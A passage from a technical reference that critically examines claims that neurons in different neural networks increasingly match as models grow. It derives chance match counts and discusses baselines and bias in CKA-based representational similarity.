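Dravid and colleagues also tested the theory on synthetic data, varying N from 1,024 to 131,072 and β from 1.5 to 3. For each combination, they solved the allocation problem, built two artificial networks with the resulting isolation scores, and generated activations for 10,000 inputs. The two networks had the same features, but each mixed in other features and noise independently. They then counted mutual nearest neighbours, as they had for real models. The count grew with exponents close to 1/β, so they concluded that the matching rule recovers the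 theory's prediction.

The difficulty is in how they built the networks. They gave a neuron to every feature with positive isolation and to no others. The number of neurons available for matching is therefore not N but r₀, which already grows as N^(1/β). Solving the allocation problem for their settings (κ = 1) shows how small these networks are. The figures are this reference's own calculation:

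| β | Neurons at N = 1,024 | Neurons at N = 131,072 | Exponent of the neuron total | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59 | about 1,390 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25 | 282 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

A rule that matched every neuron, such as one-to-one assignment, would give the same exponents. So the researchers built the exponents into the networks, and the matching rule only had to preserve them.

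The procedure probably matches nearly all of these neurons. With 10,000 inputs, unrelated neurons correlate at around 0.01 by chance, and the largest of a few hundred such correlations is around 0.03. A feature with an isolation score of only 0.1 produces a correlation of 0.09 between its two neurons, which is usually enough to make them mutual nearest neighbours. When β is 2, about 95% of the neurons have a score above 0.1. This would also explain why the exponents changed by no more than about 0.05 when the researchers varied the number of inputs from 1,000 to 100,000.

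For the same reason, the simulation can't confirm the threshold τ. At β = 2, a threshold of 1 would keep 71% of the neurons rather than 95%, but the slope is the same either way. The researchers drew each theoretical line through the first simulated point, so the plot compares only slopes.

In the simulation, the fraction of true pairs that the rule finds, q, stays nearly constant as the synthetic networks grow. If q had fallen steeply, the exponents would have come out too low. This is some evidence about lost matches, but the synthetic networks contain no near-duplicate neurons, which are a likely cause of such losses in real models.

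The simulation leaves out most of the network. At β = 2, a network with N = 131,072 should have 282 neurons with an isolated feature and about 130,800 without one. The neurons without one apparently took no part in the matching, since accidental pairs among them should have shown up in the count. In real models the procedure searches all the neurons, and with no minimum correlation it can also pair those that mix features. A fairer simulation would fill both networks up to N neurons with random mixtures of features and check whether the count still grew as N^(1/β).

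## How many matches chance produces as models grow

In the simplest case, matching by mutual nearest neighbours pairs half of all neurons by chance, at every model size. A match count made up entirely of chance pairs would then follow an exact power law with an exponent of 1.

### A table of random numbers

Take two models with N and M neurons, and fill the table of correlations with independent random numbers. An entry makes a matched pair if it is the largest in its row and also the largest in its column. The row and the column share one entry, so together they have N + M − 1. Each of these is equally likely to be the largest, which gives the entry a probability of 1/(N + M − 1). The table has N·M entries, so the expected number of pairs is

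N·M / (N + M − 1)

or about N/2 when the models are the same size. (This derivation is this reference's own.)

A neuron's best match is the highest of M random numbers. The match is mutual only if that number is also higher than the N − 1 other numbers in its column. When N and M are equal, the two groups of numbers are almost the same size, so either is about equally likely to contain the highest, and about half the neurons find a partner.

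Two models with 40,000 neurons each would have about 20,000 matched pairs, and two models with 2 million each would have about a million. These counts would barely vary between random tables. By this reference's calculation, their standard deviation is about √(N/8), where N is the number of neurons in each model, which gives 71 pairs for the smaller models and 500 for the larger. A line through such points on logarithmic axes would have an R² of almost 1, so a close fit to a power law is not evidence against chance. Moderate differences in size between the two models would barely change the exponent. If the models were equal in size at the start of a fiftyfold range and one was twice as large as the other by the end, the exponent (measured against average size) would fall by only 0.03.

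Requiring matches to be mutual removes only about half of the accidental matches in a random table, since matching in one direction returns N pairs and mutual matching returns about N/2. It doesn't remove more because both directions use the same numbers. The correlation of u with v is the correlation of v with u, so a value high enough to be the best match in one direction is likely to be the best in the other. In *Analytical calculation of neighborhood order probabilities for high dimensional Poissonic processes*, Terçariol, Kiipper and Martinez studied a related case, a single set of N points with independent random distances. A point is the nearest neighbour of its own nearest neighbour with probability (N − 1)/(2N − 3), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. When they let the distance from one point to another differ from the distance back, the probability dropped to 1/(N − 1). Similarly,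 if each model's best matches came from its own separate random table, the expected number of mutual pairs would be one, however large the models.

### Random directions in a shared space

Two trained networks usually have something in common, so a table of unrelated numbers is a poor model of them. Suppose instead that both networks carry the same d uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1, and that every neuron is a random weighted sum of these variables. No neuron in one network then has a counterpart in the other, even though the variables are shared. Each neuron corresponds to a direction in a d-dimensional space, and the correlation between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their directions.

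The expected number of matched pairs is exactly the same as before. The argument is again this reference's own. Take a neuron a in model A and a neuron b in model B, and let c be the share of all directions that are closer to a than b is. By symmetry, the same share is closer to b than a is. The two neurons are mutual nearest neighbours if none of the other M − 1 neurons in B falls in the first region and none of the other N − 1 neurons in A falls in the second. That has probability (1 − c)^(N+M−2). Since b's direction is random, c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and averaging over those values gives

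∫₀¹ (1 − c)^(N+M−2) dc = 1/(N + M − 1)

The number of chance matches does not depend on the number of dimensions. Two networks whose neurons are random directions in a shared space have about N/2 matched pairs, whether that space has 10 dimensions or 1,000.

This independence from dimension holds only for comparisons between two sets. Ecologists and statisticians have studied mutual nearest neighbours since the 1950s, mostly within a single set of points, where dimension does matter. Bahadır and Ceyhan (2016), in *On the Number of Reflexive and Shared Nearest Neighbor Pairs*, confirm that n random points on a line form n/3 mutual pairs on average, so two thirds of the points are in a mutual pair. Terçariol and colleagues report that this share is 16/27 in three dimensions and approaches one half as the number of dimensions grows. Within one set, the regions around the two points overlap,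 and a third point in the overlap would prevent the match in both directions. Between two models, one region has to be free of B's neurons and the other free of A's, so the overlap makes no difference.

The image-matching research from which the Rosetta Neuron papers took their rule contains a closely related result. Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016), in *Best-Buddies Similarity*, considered two large sets of points, P and Q, drawn independently from densities f and g. They proved in one dimension that a point of P at position x has a mutual nearest neighbour in Q with probability g(x)/(f(x) + g(x)). Averaged over P, the matched share is

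∫ f·g/(f + g) dx

which is 1/2 when the densities are equal and smaller when they differ. This is the precise form of the claim that mutual nearest neighbours tend to come from the same distribution. It supports using the rule to find an object in a new image, where the aim is to locate a region with a similar mix of colours and textures. It gives much less support to the idea that a matched pair of neurons does the same job, because half of the points find partners even though every point was drawn independently. Oron and colleagues themselves warn that their matched pairs are not necessarily true corresponding points.

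Accidental pairs in a shared space can also be strongly correlated. With 40,000 random directions per model in a 10-dimensional space, a typical neuron's best match has a correlation above 0.9, and with 2 million it is about 0.97. In 1,000 dimensions, the figures are about 0.13 and 0.16. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 would therefore remove nearly all the accidental pairs in 1,000 dimensions but almost none in 10. The effect on real models depends on how many dimensions account for most of their neurons' activity, which can be far fewer than the number of neurons.

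### When fewer than half of the neurons match

The N/2 result assumes that the two models' neurons have the same density as each other at every point in the space. Suppose that 80% of model A's neurons respond to code and 20% to prose, that model B has the opposite mix, and that neurons are random directions within each group. The formula from Oron and colleagues then gives matches for 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of each model's neurons from each group, for a total of 32% rather than 50%. Their proof covers one dimension, but the argument about regions extends it to more. If the mismatch stays the same as models grow, it lowers the number of matches but leaves the exponent at 1.

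The result also assumes that there are no hubs, which are neurons that are the nearest neighbour of many others. Hubs make many nearest-neighbour relations one-sided, as Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues explain in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (2012). In an extreme case where only 1% of the neurons in each model are ever a best match, both neurons in every mutual pair must come from that 1%. Two models with 40,000 neurons each would then have 400 hubs each and about 200 matched pairs, instead of the 20,000 expected without hubs.

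Hubs are common in high-dimensional data. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The skewness of these counts, which is near zero when no points have unusually high counts, rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Skewness also tended to rise with dimension across 50 real data sets. *GICDM* (2026) shows that the share of antihubs, points that are never among another point's nearest neighbours, also grows with dimension in Gaussian data.

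This happens because distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. A point slightly closer than most to the centre of the data is then slightly closer to almost every other point, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of many points it doesn't particularly resemble. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls such points "nuisance hubs".

Correlation removes one cause of hubs, because standardising the activations puts every neuron at the same distance from the origin. In Radovanović and colleagues' experiment, normally distributed points compared by cosine were the visible exception to the rise in hubs. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) similarly found that scaling such points to unit length cut the skewness from 11.6 to 0.4 in the highest dimension tested. Assuming no hubs is therefore reasonable for random directions, but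 less so for real neurons, whose directions are not spread evenly. For example, if many neurons in both models react to the beginning of a sequence, a neuron that does little else could correlate slightly with all of them.

The share of neurons that are hubs affects the exponent as well as the number of accidental pairs. If hubs stay at 1% of neurons, the expected number of accidental pairs still grows in proportion to N. If their share instead shrinks from 1% at 40,000 neurons to 0.2% at 2 million, the expected number grows from 200 to about 2,000, which is an exponent of roughly 0.6. Chance can therefore produce an exponent in the range that Dravid and colleagues reported. Their result does rule out the simplest version of the chance explanation, in which a constant half of all neurons match, because the share of neurons they matched falls as models grow.

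A shared space without shared neurons could produce their result in a similar way. If only some neurons in each model represent the shared variables, the number of these neurons grows as N^0.6, and the rest produce few pairs, then the matching procedure would pair about half of the neurons in the shared space. The number of matches would also grow as N^0.6, even though no neuron has a true counterpart.

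When Dravid and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, they found only 20 to 100 pairs, whereas a table of independent numbers would give tens of thousands. Accidental correlations between real neurons are evidently far from independent, perhaps partly because of hubs, and they produce too few pairs to explain the trend. The small count doesn't rule out a shared space, because shuffling destroys that too.

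### The best correlation that chance produces

A fixed cut-off removes weak accidental pairs, but a larger model offers each neuron more candidates, and the best of more candidates is higher. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, gives a limit for this effect. Suppose we compare one normally distributed variable with M unrelated variables, using n independent observations. When M is large, the strongest correlation, positive or negative, is very unlikely to exceed

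√(1 − M^(−2/(n−2)))

| Independent observations (n) | 40,000 candidates | 2 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The typical best positive correlation is somewhat below the limit. With 100 observations, it is about 0.40 for 40,000 candidates and 0.47 for 2 million.

These small increases can greatly raise the number of chance matches. Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, studied how many unrelated variables pass a correlation cut-off by chance. The number stays close to zero as the cut-off is lowered, then rises sharply once the cut-off reaches a critical value. For 500 unrelated variables, the critical value is 0.41 with 100 observations, 0.56 with 50 and 0.96 with 10. It rises with the number of variables, so a cut-off that lets through few chance matches in a small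 model can let through many in a large one.

Their formula for a single data set can be adapted to two models. If p is the probability that an unrelated pair of neurons exceeds the cut-off, the expected number of neurons in A with at least one accidental match is

N · (1 − (1 − p)^M)

With 100 independent observations and a cut-off of 0.5, p is about 6 in 100 million for positive correlations. The table shows how many chance matches this implies, and how many mutual nearest neighbours occur in a table of random values. The figures are our own calculations.

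| Rule applied to unrelated neurons | 40,000 neurons per model | 2 million neurons per model | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, no cut-off | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Best match above 0.5, n = 100 | about 90 | about 220,000 | almost 2 |
| Best match above 0.5, n = 200 | 0 | 0.1 | not measurable |

The exponent is close to 2 in the middle row because the number of neurons and the number of candidates for each have both grown fiftyfold. It would fall towards 1 in still larger models, once most neurons had an accidental match. Doubling the number of observations removes the problem. This agrees with *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (2015), which calculates that 200 observations are enough to reliably detect correlations above 0.6 among ten billion variables, and that fewer than 100 are enough among ten thousand.

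With few enough observations, accidental matches above a cut-off should therefore make a count rise steeply with model size. The counts from Gurnee and colleagues instead fell from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium, but their stricter test also makes accidental matches much less likely than in this calculation. Similar inflation affects scores for whole layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that reporting the best score from many layer pairs favours deeper models.

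### Why ten million tokens can amount to far fewer observations

With ten million independent observations, the best chance correlation among 2 million candidates would be below 0.002. But neighbouring tokens are not independent. They belong to the same sentence, the same document and usually the same language. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give a correlation the same precision. A standard approximation for two unrelated neurons u and v recorded over T tokens is

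n ≈ T / (1 + 2·Σₖ ρᵤ(k)·ρᵥ(k))

where ρᵤ(k) is the correlation between u's activations at positions k tokens apart. A neuron that responds to single words has values of ρ close to zero, and n stays close to T. If two neurons' activations change so slowly that ρ(k) is 0.99^k for both, ten million tokens are worth only about 100,000 independent ones.

The loss of independent observations is greater for neurons that respond to a property of the whole document, such as its language or whether it is computer code. For these neurons, each sequence is effectively one observation. Dravid and colleagues sampled their sequences independently, but not the tokens within them. If each sequence had 1,000 tokens, ten million tokens would contain 10,000 independent observations. Similarly, their 50,000 images contain many more patches, but a neuron that responds only to an image's category has just 1,000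 categories to respond to.

Even with only 10,000 observations, the best chance correlation would stay near 0.05, far below any cut-off in use. Neurons that fire rarely are more of a problem. If such a neuron is active on a handful of tokens, those activations account for nearly all of its variance, and its correlation with another rare neuron depends on whether the two happen to fire on the same tokens. Zhang's limit doesn't cover this case, because it requires one variable to be normally distributed.

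Suppose a neuron fires throughout 5 of 10,000 documents and is silent in the rest, and each candidate neuron in the other model does the same with its own 5 documents, chosen at random. Sharing one document gives a correlation of about 0.2, and sharing two gives about 0.4. Among 40,000 candidates, about 100 would share one document with the neuron, and the chance that any shared two would be less than one in ten. Among 2 million candidates, about four would share two. The best chance correlation thus doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 between the smaller and the larger model. Zhang's formula would give 0.4 for 2 million candidates if there were only about 170 observations, although the researchers had run ten million tokens.

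This is an extreme example, and such neurons would inflate a count only if a model had many of them and the cut-off were low enough. But it suggests that researchers who use a cut-off should report how many separate documents activate each matched neuron, as well as how many tokens they ran. Extra tokens would make these coincidences less likely if they came from new documents, but not if they came from longer extracts of the same ones.

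More data would not reduce the number of chance matches between mutual nearest neighbours. In a table of independent random numbers, a hundred times as many observations would make accidental correlations about ten times smaller, but the expected number of pairs would stay at N/2 because the rule depends only on which correlations are largest.

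## What untrained networks, shuffled inputs and rotated neurons test as baselines

Researchers have to run the same procedure on a baseline to find out how many matched pairs are accidental, because more data can't show this. The table compares three baselines.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Architecture, number of neurons, real inputs | Everything learned | Growth caused by a larger pool of candidates |
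| Shuffled inputs | Trained neurons and the correlations within each model | Every relation between the two models | Growth caused by accidental correlations between trained neurons |
| Rotated neurons | Trained activity and any shared space | Individual neurons | A shared space that looks like shared neurons |

None of them can confirm the exponent, because none shows how many true pairs the rule misses.

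### Untrained networks

For the untrained baseline, researchers give each network new random weights, using its architecture's prescribed initialization, and repeat the matching on the same inputs. Dravid and colleagues did this for language and vision models of increasing size, with three random seeds, and found few matches and no systematic trend with size. The untrained networks had as many neurons as the trained ones, so a larger pool of candidates alone doesn't make the number of matches grow.

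Other interpretability methods do worse on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects examples. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's output, can look just as plausible after someone randomises the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in transformers that have never been trained. The paper's remedy is to run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and compute

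p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

In one of the paper's experiments, a simple classifier used each layer of BERT, an older language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. But the same classifier did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the copies. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. A word's identity is strong evidence of its part of speech, and random layers preserve much of that information.

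Neuron matching does better on this kind of test than those classifiers do, but three seeds are few. With B = 3, p can't fall below 0.25 at any one model size, whereas with B = 20 it could fall to 0.048. This is a minor weakness, because the evidence is that one count grows across several model sizes while the other stays flat. A single matching run takes up to 192 GPU-hours, so 20 runs for the largest models would take about 3,800. Researchers could get more out of the same runs by fitting a slope to each seed's counts and comparing those slopes with the trained models' slope.

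A more serious limitation is that untrained neurons don't fire like trained ones. An untrained neuron's input is a sum of many random terms, so its values before the nonlinearity should roughly follow a normal distribution. Gurnee and colleagues found that trained neurons with roughly normal values are typically the ones without a counterpart in other models, while neurons that recur across models are usually off and occasionally fire very strongly. Neurons that fire rarely are also the most likely to correlate by coincidence, and an untrained network probably has few of them.

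### Shuffled inputs

Shuffling avoids this problem because it uses trained networks. Dravid and colleagues recorded both models' activations on the usual data, shuffled one model's token positions, and matched the neurons as before. Each neuron kept the same set of activations, but its value on one token was now compared with the other model's value on an unrelated token. Over three shuffles at each model size, they found roughly 20 to 100 matches and no power law.

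The count is far below the N/2 expected from independent random numbers because the researchers applied the same reordering to all of a model's neurons. Two neurons that fired together before the shuffle therefore still fire together afterwards, and their accidental correlations with the other model's neurons are nearly identical. If the researchers had shuffled every neuron in both models separately, the count should have been close to N/2. This explanation and the calculations that follow are this reference's own.

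Two neurons match when each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning that their correlation is the highest in both its row and its column of the correlation table. When the correlations are unrelated to one another, such pairs occur throughout the table. When many neurons respond alike, they form a few large groups. Neurons near the edge of a group have their nearest neighbours closer to its centre, and the central neurons become hubs, the nearest neighbours of many others. Each hub can match at most one of those neurons, so a whole group may contribute a single pair.

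A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each model's activity consists of just two independent patterns, and that every neuron is a mixture of them. Each neuron is then a direction on a circle. Suppose also that the neurons point evenly in all directions. After the shuffle, the accidental correlations between the two circles reduce to two links, each joining a direction in one model to a direction in the other. Let ρ be the strength of the weaker link divided by that of the stronger. With many neurons, the expected number of matched pairs is

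2(1 + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

The number of matching pairs doesn't depend on N. If ρ is 0.5, about three pairs match, whether the models have 40,000 neurons or 2 million. A neuron's nearest neighbour lies closer to the strong link than the neuron does, and the neighbour's own nearest neighbour lies closer still, so few neurons are each other's nearest neighbours. The count returns to N/2 only when the two links are equally strong.

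Real networks have far more than two patterns, and more patterns allow more matches. With hundreds of equally strong patterns, the shuffled table would look almost random and the count would approach N/2. A count of 20 to 100 therefore suggests that a few patterns account for much of the activity in trained models. Counting how often each neuron is a nearest neighbour in the shuffled data would be an easy way to check this.

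The shuffled result is good evidence against the idea that accidental pairs cause the growth, because the baseline uses trained neurons with their real distributions and still shows no trend. Subtracting a flat number of accidental pairs would make the growth slightly steeper. For example, if the count rose from 500 to 5,000 over a fiftyfold range of sizes and 100 pairs were accidental at each end, removing them would raise the exponent from 0.59 to 0.64.

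Shuffling individual tokens makes the baseline too easy to beat. If a neuron fires throughout five documents, the shuffle scatters its activity over the whole data set. This removes chance correlations at the document level, which ten million tokens may be too few to average out. A stricter baseline would shuffle whole documents and keep the tokens inside each one in order. Some neurons would still match because they respond only to a token's position in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons, mostly in the first three layers. Shifting each document by a random number of tokens would break those matches.

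### Whether a shared space could produce the growth

Shuffling inputs can't show whether the original matches came from shared neurons or only from a shared space. Both explanations fit the match count equally well, a problem that *The Dead Salmons* calls non-identifiability. More tokens or shuffles wouldn't help. Researchers need a measurement that would come out differently under the two explanations.

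Untrained networks provide some evidence that not every shared space produces N/2 matches. When two untrained language models read the same text, every comma gets the same random starting vector within each model. The two models' neurons therefore share some information about which word is where, even though no neuron in one has a designed or learned counterpart in the other. If any shared space produced N/2 matches, untrained networks would have tens of thousands, but Dravid and colleagues found only a few.

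The formula for two patterns, which applies to real as well as accidental links between models, suggests why. The N/2 result for a shared space holds only if the models share every pattern equally well. If one pattern correlates at 0.9 between the models and the other at 0.81, then ρ is 0.9 and only about 19 pairs match. Even with ρ at 0.99, only about 200 pairs match. Common words dominate what two untrained networks share, so the links between them are probably very unequal. The count would fall less sharply in a space with many more dimensions, because no model has enough neurons to fill the space.

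This makes the shared-space explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Trained models share much more than the identity of words, and their neurons don't point evenly in all directions. The models may share many patterns about equally well, and the number of such patterns may grow with model size.

A better baseline would keep some trained weights and randomise the rest. *The Dead Salmons* kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, the vectors that represent its tokens at the input, randomised the transformer blocks above them, and tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activity on their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the output of the last random block still explained 38%. The fully trained model did only slightly better, although the difference was statistically significant by its last layers.

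Researchers could match neurons between two such hybrids, each with a learned space of word meanings but no learned MLP neurons. If the match count grew with model size, a shared space would be enough to produce the trend. If the count stayed flat, that would be stronger evidence against this explanation than fully untrained networks can give, but the test would not cover anything the models share only in their deeper layers.

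Dravid and colleagues also report that one family of trained models doesn't follow the scaling law. When they matched DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with image generators, the counts did not rise consistently with size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its intermediate representations statistically close to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suggest that this changes how neurons organise features.

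DINOv3, presented as a failure case, also works as a baseline. The models are trained, the inputs line up, and the pool of candidates grows, yet the procedure finds no clear power law. So the procedure doesn't produce the trend for every family of capable vision models. If DINOv3 shares as rich a space with the generators as DINOv2 does, the result would also count against the shared-space explanation, but whether it does would have to be measured. The result also limits how general the scaling law can be, because a change in training was apparently enough to remove it.

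### Rotated neurons

The most direct test for a shared space is to replace the neurons while keeping the space. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they compared training runs of GPT-2, by multiplying all the activations in one layer by a matrix of random numbers. In GPT2-medium, this turns a layer of 4,096 neurons into 4,096 random mixtures of those neurons, which together contain the same information. The matrix isn't exactly a rotation, but correlation ignores scale, so each mixture still amounts to a random direction in the layer's space.

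The score they compared with the 0.5 cut-off is a neuron's excess correlation:

excess(i) = average over models m of [ maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxⱼ r̄(i, j) ]

Here r(i, j) is the correlation of neuron i with neuron j in model m, and r̄(i, j) is neuron i's correlation with random mixture j. The correlations exclude padding, line breaks and the beginning-of-sequence marker, where very many neurons might respond alike.

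Suppose a neuron has a perfect twin in the other model, and the 4,096 neurons in the twin's layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance. By this reference's calculation, the best random mixture of those neurons then has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the original neuron, so the excess is 0.94 and the neuron passes easily. If the layer's activity instead has only ten dimensions, the best mixture reaches about 0.87, so the excess is 0.13 and the neuron fails despite having a perfect twin.

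The test is therefore strict in a space with few dimensions, as it should be, because a high correlation there is no evidence of a shared neuron. But it can also reject neurons that really are shared, if they follow a pattern that dominates the layer. These rejections would distort a scaling law if such patterns became more or less dominant as models grew.

Gurnee and colleagues found that high correlations were consistent across training runs. A typical neuron's best correlation was only 0.05 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one. For neurons that passed the test, the difference was about 0.1, so their high correlations are unlikely to be accidents of a single comparison.

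The paper gives its results mainly as shares, which this table converts to counts:

| Model | Neurons | Share that passed | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | about 1,210 |

(For GPT2-medium the paper also gives a direct count of 1,253, slightly more than the share implies.)

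A power law fitted through the two GPT-2 models has an exponent of about −0.2. If Pythia-160M replaces the smaller GPT-2 model, the exponent is about 1. Neither is near the 0.5 to 0.7 that Dravid and colleagues found, and the two estimates differ so much that a two-model comparison can establish little.

The distributions of correlations in GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M are almost identical, while GPT2-small's is different, so GPT2-small is probably the outlier. Pythia and GPT-2 are also hard to compare because they were trained on different data and only GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. These numbers therefore neither support the scaling law nor give a reason to reject it.

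*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applied the same baseline to five GPT2-small models during training. The share of neurons that passed rose from 4.74% (about 1,750 neurons) a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% (about 2,100) at three quarters. Both figures are higher than the 4.16% from Gurnee and colleagues, even though the models come from the same collection. One likely reason is that the later study compared models one pair at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four pairs. The later study also used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million. Differences in method can evidently change the count by a third or more, so a scaling study has to use the same test at every model size.

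Most of the neurons that would pass three quarters of the way through training would probably already pass at one quarter. A partly trained network is therefore a poor substitute for an untrained one as a baseline, unless researchers stop its training much earlier.

The rotation baseline can also produce a negative result. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used image networks to predict brain scans of a person looking at photographs. Rotating a network's activity doesn't change how well all its dimensions together predict the scans, because a linear prediction can undo the rotation. They therefore kept only the most useful dimensions and refitted the prediction. If a few original neurons predict better than the same number of rotated dimensions, the individual neurons matter.

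In some networks, individual neurons were more specialised than random directions, but in others they were hardly more so. Training made a difference even within the same architecture, as vision transformers trained on captioned images or without labels had more specialised neurons than those trained to classify images. Robinson and Bonner studied the outputs of layers rather than the neurons inside MLP layers, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so makes individual neurons more likely to matter. Still, their result suggests that the scaling law should be tested against a rotation baseline in every model family, since one family's result may not hold for another.

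### A rotation baseline for the scaling law

Dravid and colleagues report no rotation baseline in their 2026 paper. One could run it as follows, by this reference's own design:

1. Choose one model in each pair. Rescale its neurons to equal variance, so that a few very active ones don't dominate every mixture.
2. For each layer, draw a random rotation matrix and multiply the layer's activations by it.
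3. Match the mixtures with the other model's neurons by mutual nearest neighbours and count the pairs.
4. Repeat this with several matrices at every model size, and fit a power law to the counts.

Most of the computation for the rotation baseline goes into repeating the matching, and the rotation adds little. Rotating a layer combines each neuron with the others in that layer, while matching compares it with every neuron in the other model. For two models of equal size with L layers each, rotation adds roughly 1/L to the matching computation, or about 4% for GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers.

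If the rotated count stayed close to the real one and grew with a similar exponent, the scaling law would describe a shared space. If it stayed at a few dozen pairs, as in the shuffled data, the growth would depend on individual neurons. If it grew but stayed well below the real count, part of the original exponent would come from the shared space, so researchers should fit the difference between the two counts.

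A low rotated count could arise even if the original neurons' directions are not special. A mixture of thousands of neurons is active nearly all the time, whereas the neurons that recur across models fire rarely, and this difference alone may make them match poorly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rotate the inputs to the nonlinearity, W·h + b, before applying φ, and adjust each mixture's offset so that it fires as often as the neuron it replaces.

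The rotation baseline only compares neurons with arbitrary directions. Two neurons that differ by a rotation of 30 degrees still have a correlation of 0.87. In a wide layer where random mixtures of neurons reach only 0.06, their excess correlation is 0.81, so they easily pass as a match. A good result on this baseline would show that neurons in different models tend to line up in similar directions, but not that matched neurons have the same function.

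## How recalibration changed the trend in whole-representation similarity

Researchers have already tested another claim about convergence with model size for artefacts, over several rounds. This claim concerns how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, rather than whether they share individual neurons.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models recover more of that reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as models see only images and captions. They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Larger models can get closer to the best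 representation. Deep networks favour simple solutions, and this preference may strengthen as they grow. They cited the 2023 work on Rosetta Neurons as an example of convergence.

Their best-known evidence compares vision models with language models. They gave images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

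A representation here is the vector that one layer of a model produces for an input. Two models' vectors can differ in length, and their coordinates have no common meaning, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, they found the k inputs with the closest vectors in each model, and averaged the fraction that the two lists have in common:

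overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists, and n is the number of inputs. If an image of a lighthouse and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, that item scores 0.3. The neighbours are inputs, not neurons, even though this measure and neuron matching both draw on the "best buddies" idea from image matching.

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, researchers make a table of the similarity between every two inputs, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. The linear version can also be written in terms of the vectors' coordinates, x for one model and y for the other:

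CKA = Σᵢⱼ cov(xᵢ, yⱼ)² / √[Σᵢⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)² · Σᵢⱼ cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)²]

The numerator of CKA sums the squared covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. Neuron matching starts from a similar table of pairwise values but picks out individual entries. Because CKA sums over the whole table, rotating either model's coordinates leaves it unchanged, so it can detect whether two models share a space but not whether they share individual neurons.

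The highest overlap between language and vision models in the 2024 comparison was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which model size can raise these scores without any convergence.

The CKA score expected by chance depends partly on the model's width d, the number of coordinates in its vectors. Unrelated coordinates still have small accidental covariances, and because CKA squares them, they add up instead of canceling. For coordinates with variance 1 and n inputs, each squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1), so the total for two models with d coordinates each is d²/(n − 1). Dividing by CKA's denominator gives a chance score of roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n. For independent coordinates with equal variance, this reference's own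 calculation gives about d/(n + d) at any width. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score would then be 0.16 at a width of 192 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance score.

Width also inflates the score when the models really do have something in common. If unlimited data would give a CKA of ρ², the same approximation gives

(ρ² + d/n) / (1 + d/n)

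for n inputs. A true value of 0.2 would appear as 0.60 at d = n and as 0.91 at d = 8n. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true value. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same overestimate in work on tracing which language model another model derives from, where one existing method uses only 200 inputs. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself, corrects the problem. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure and neighbour overlap only as a supporting one.

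Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. Its chance value, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width and is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

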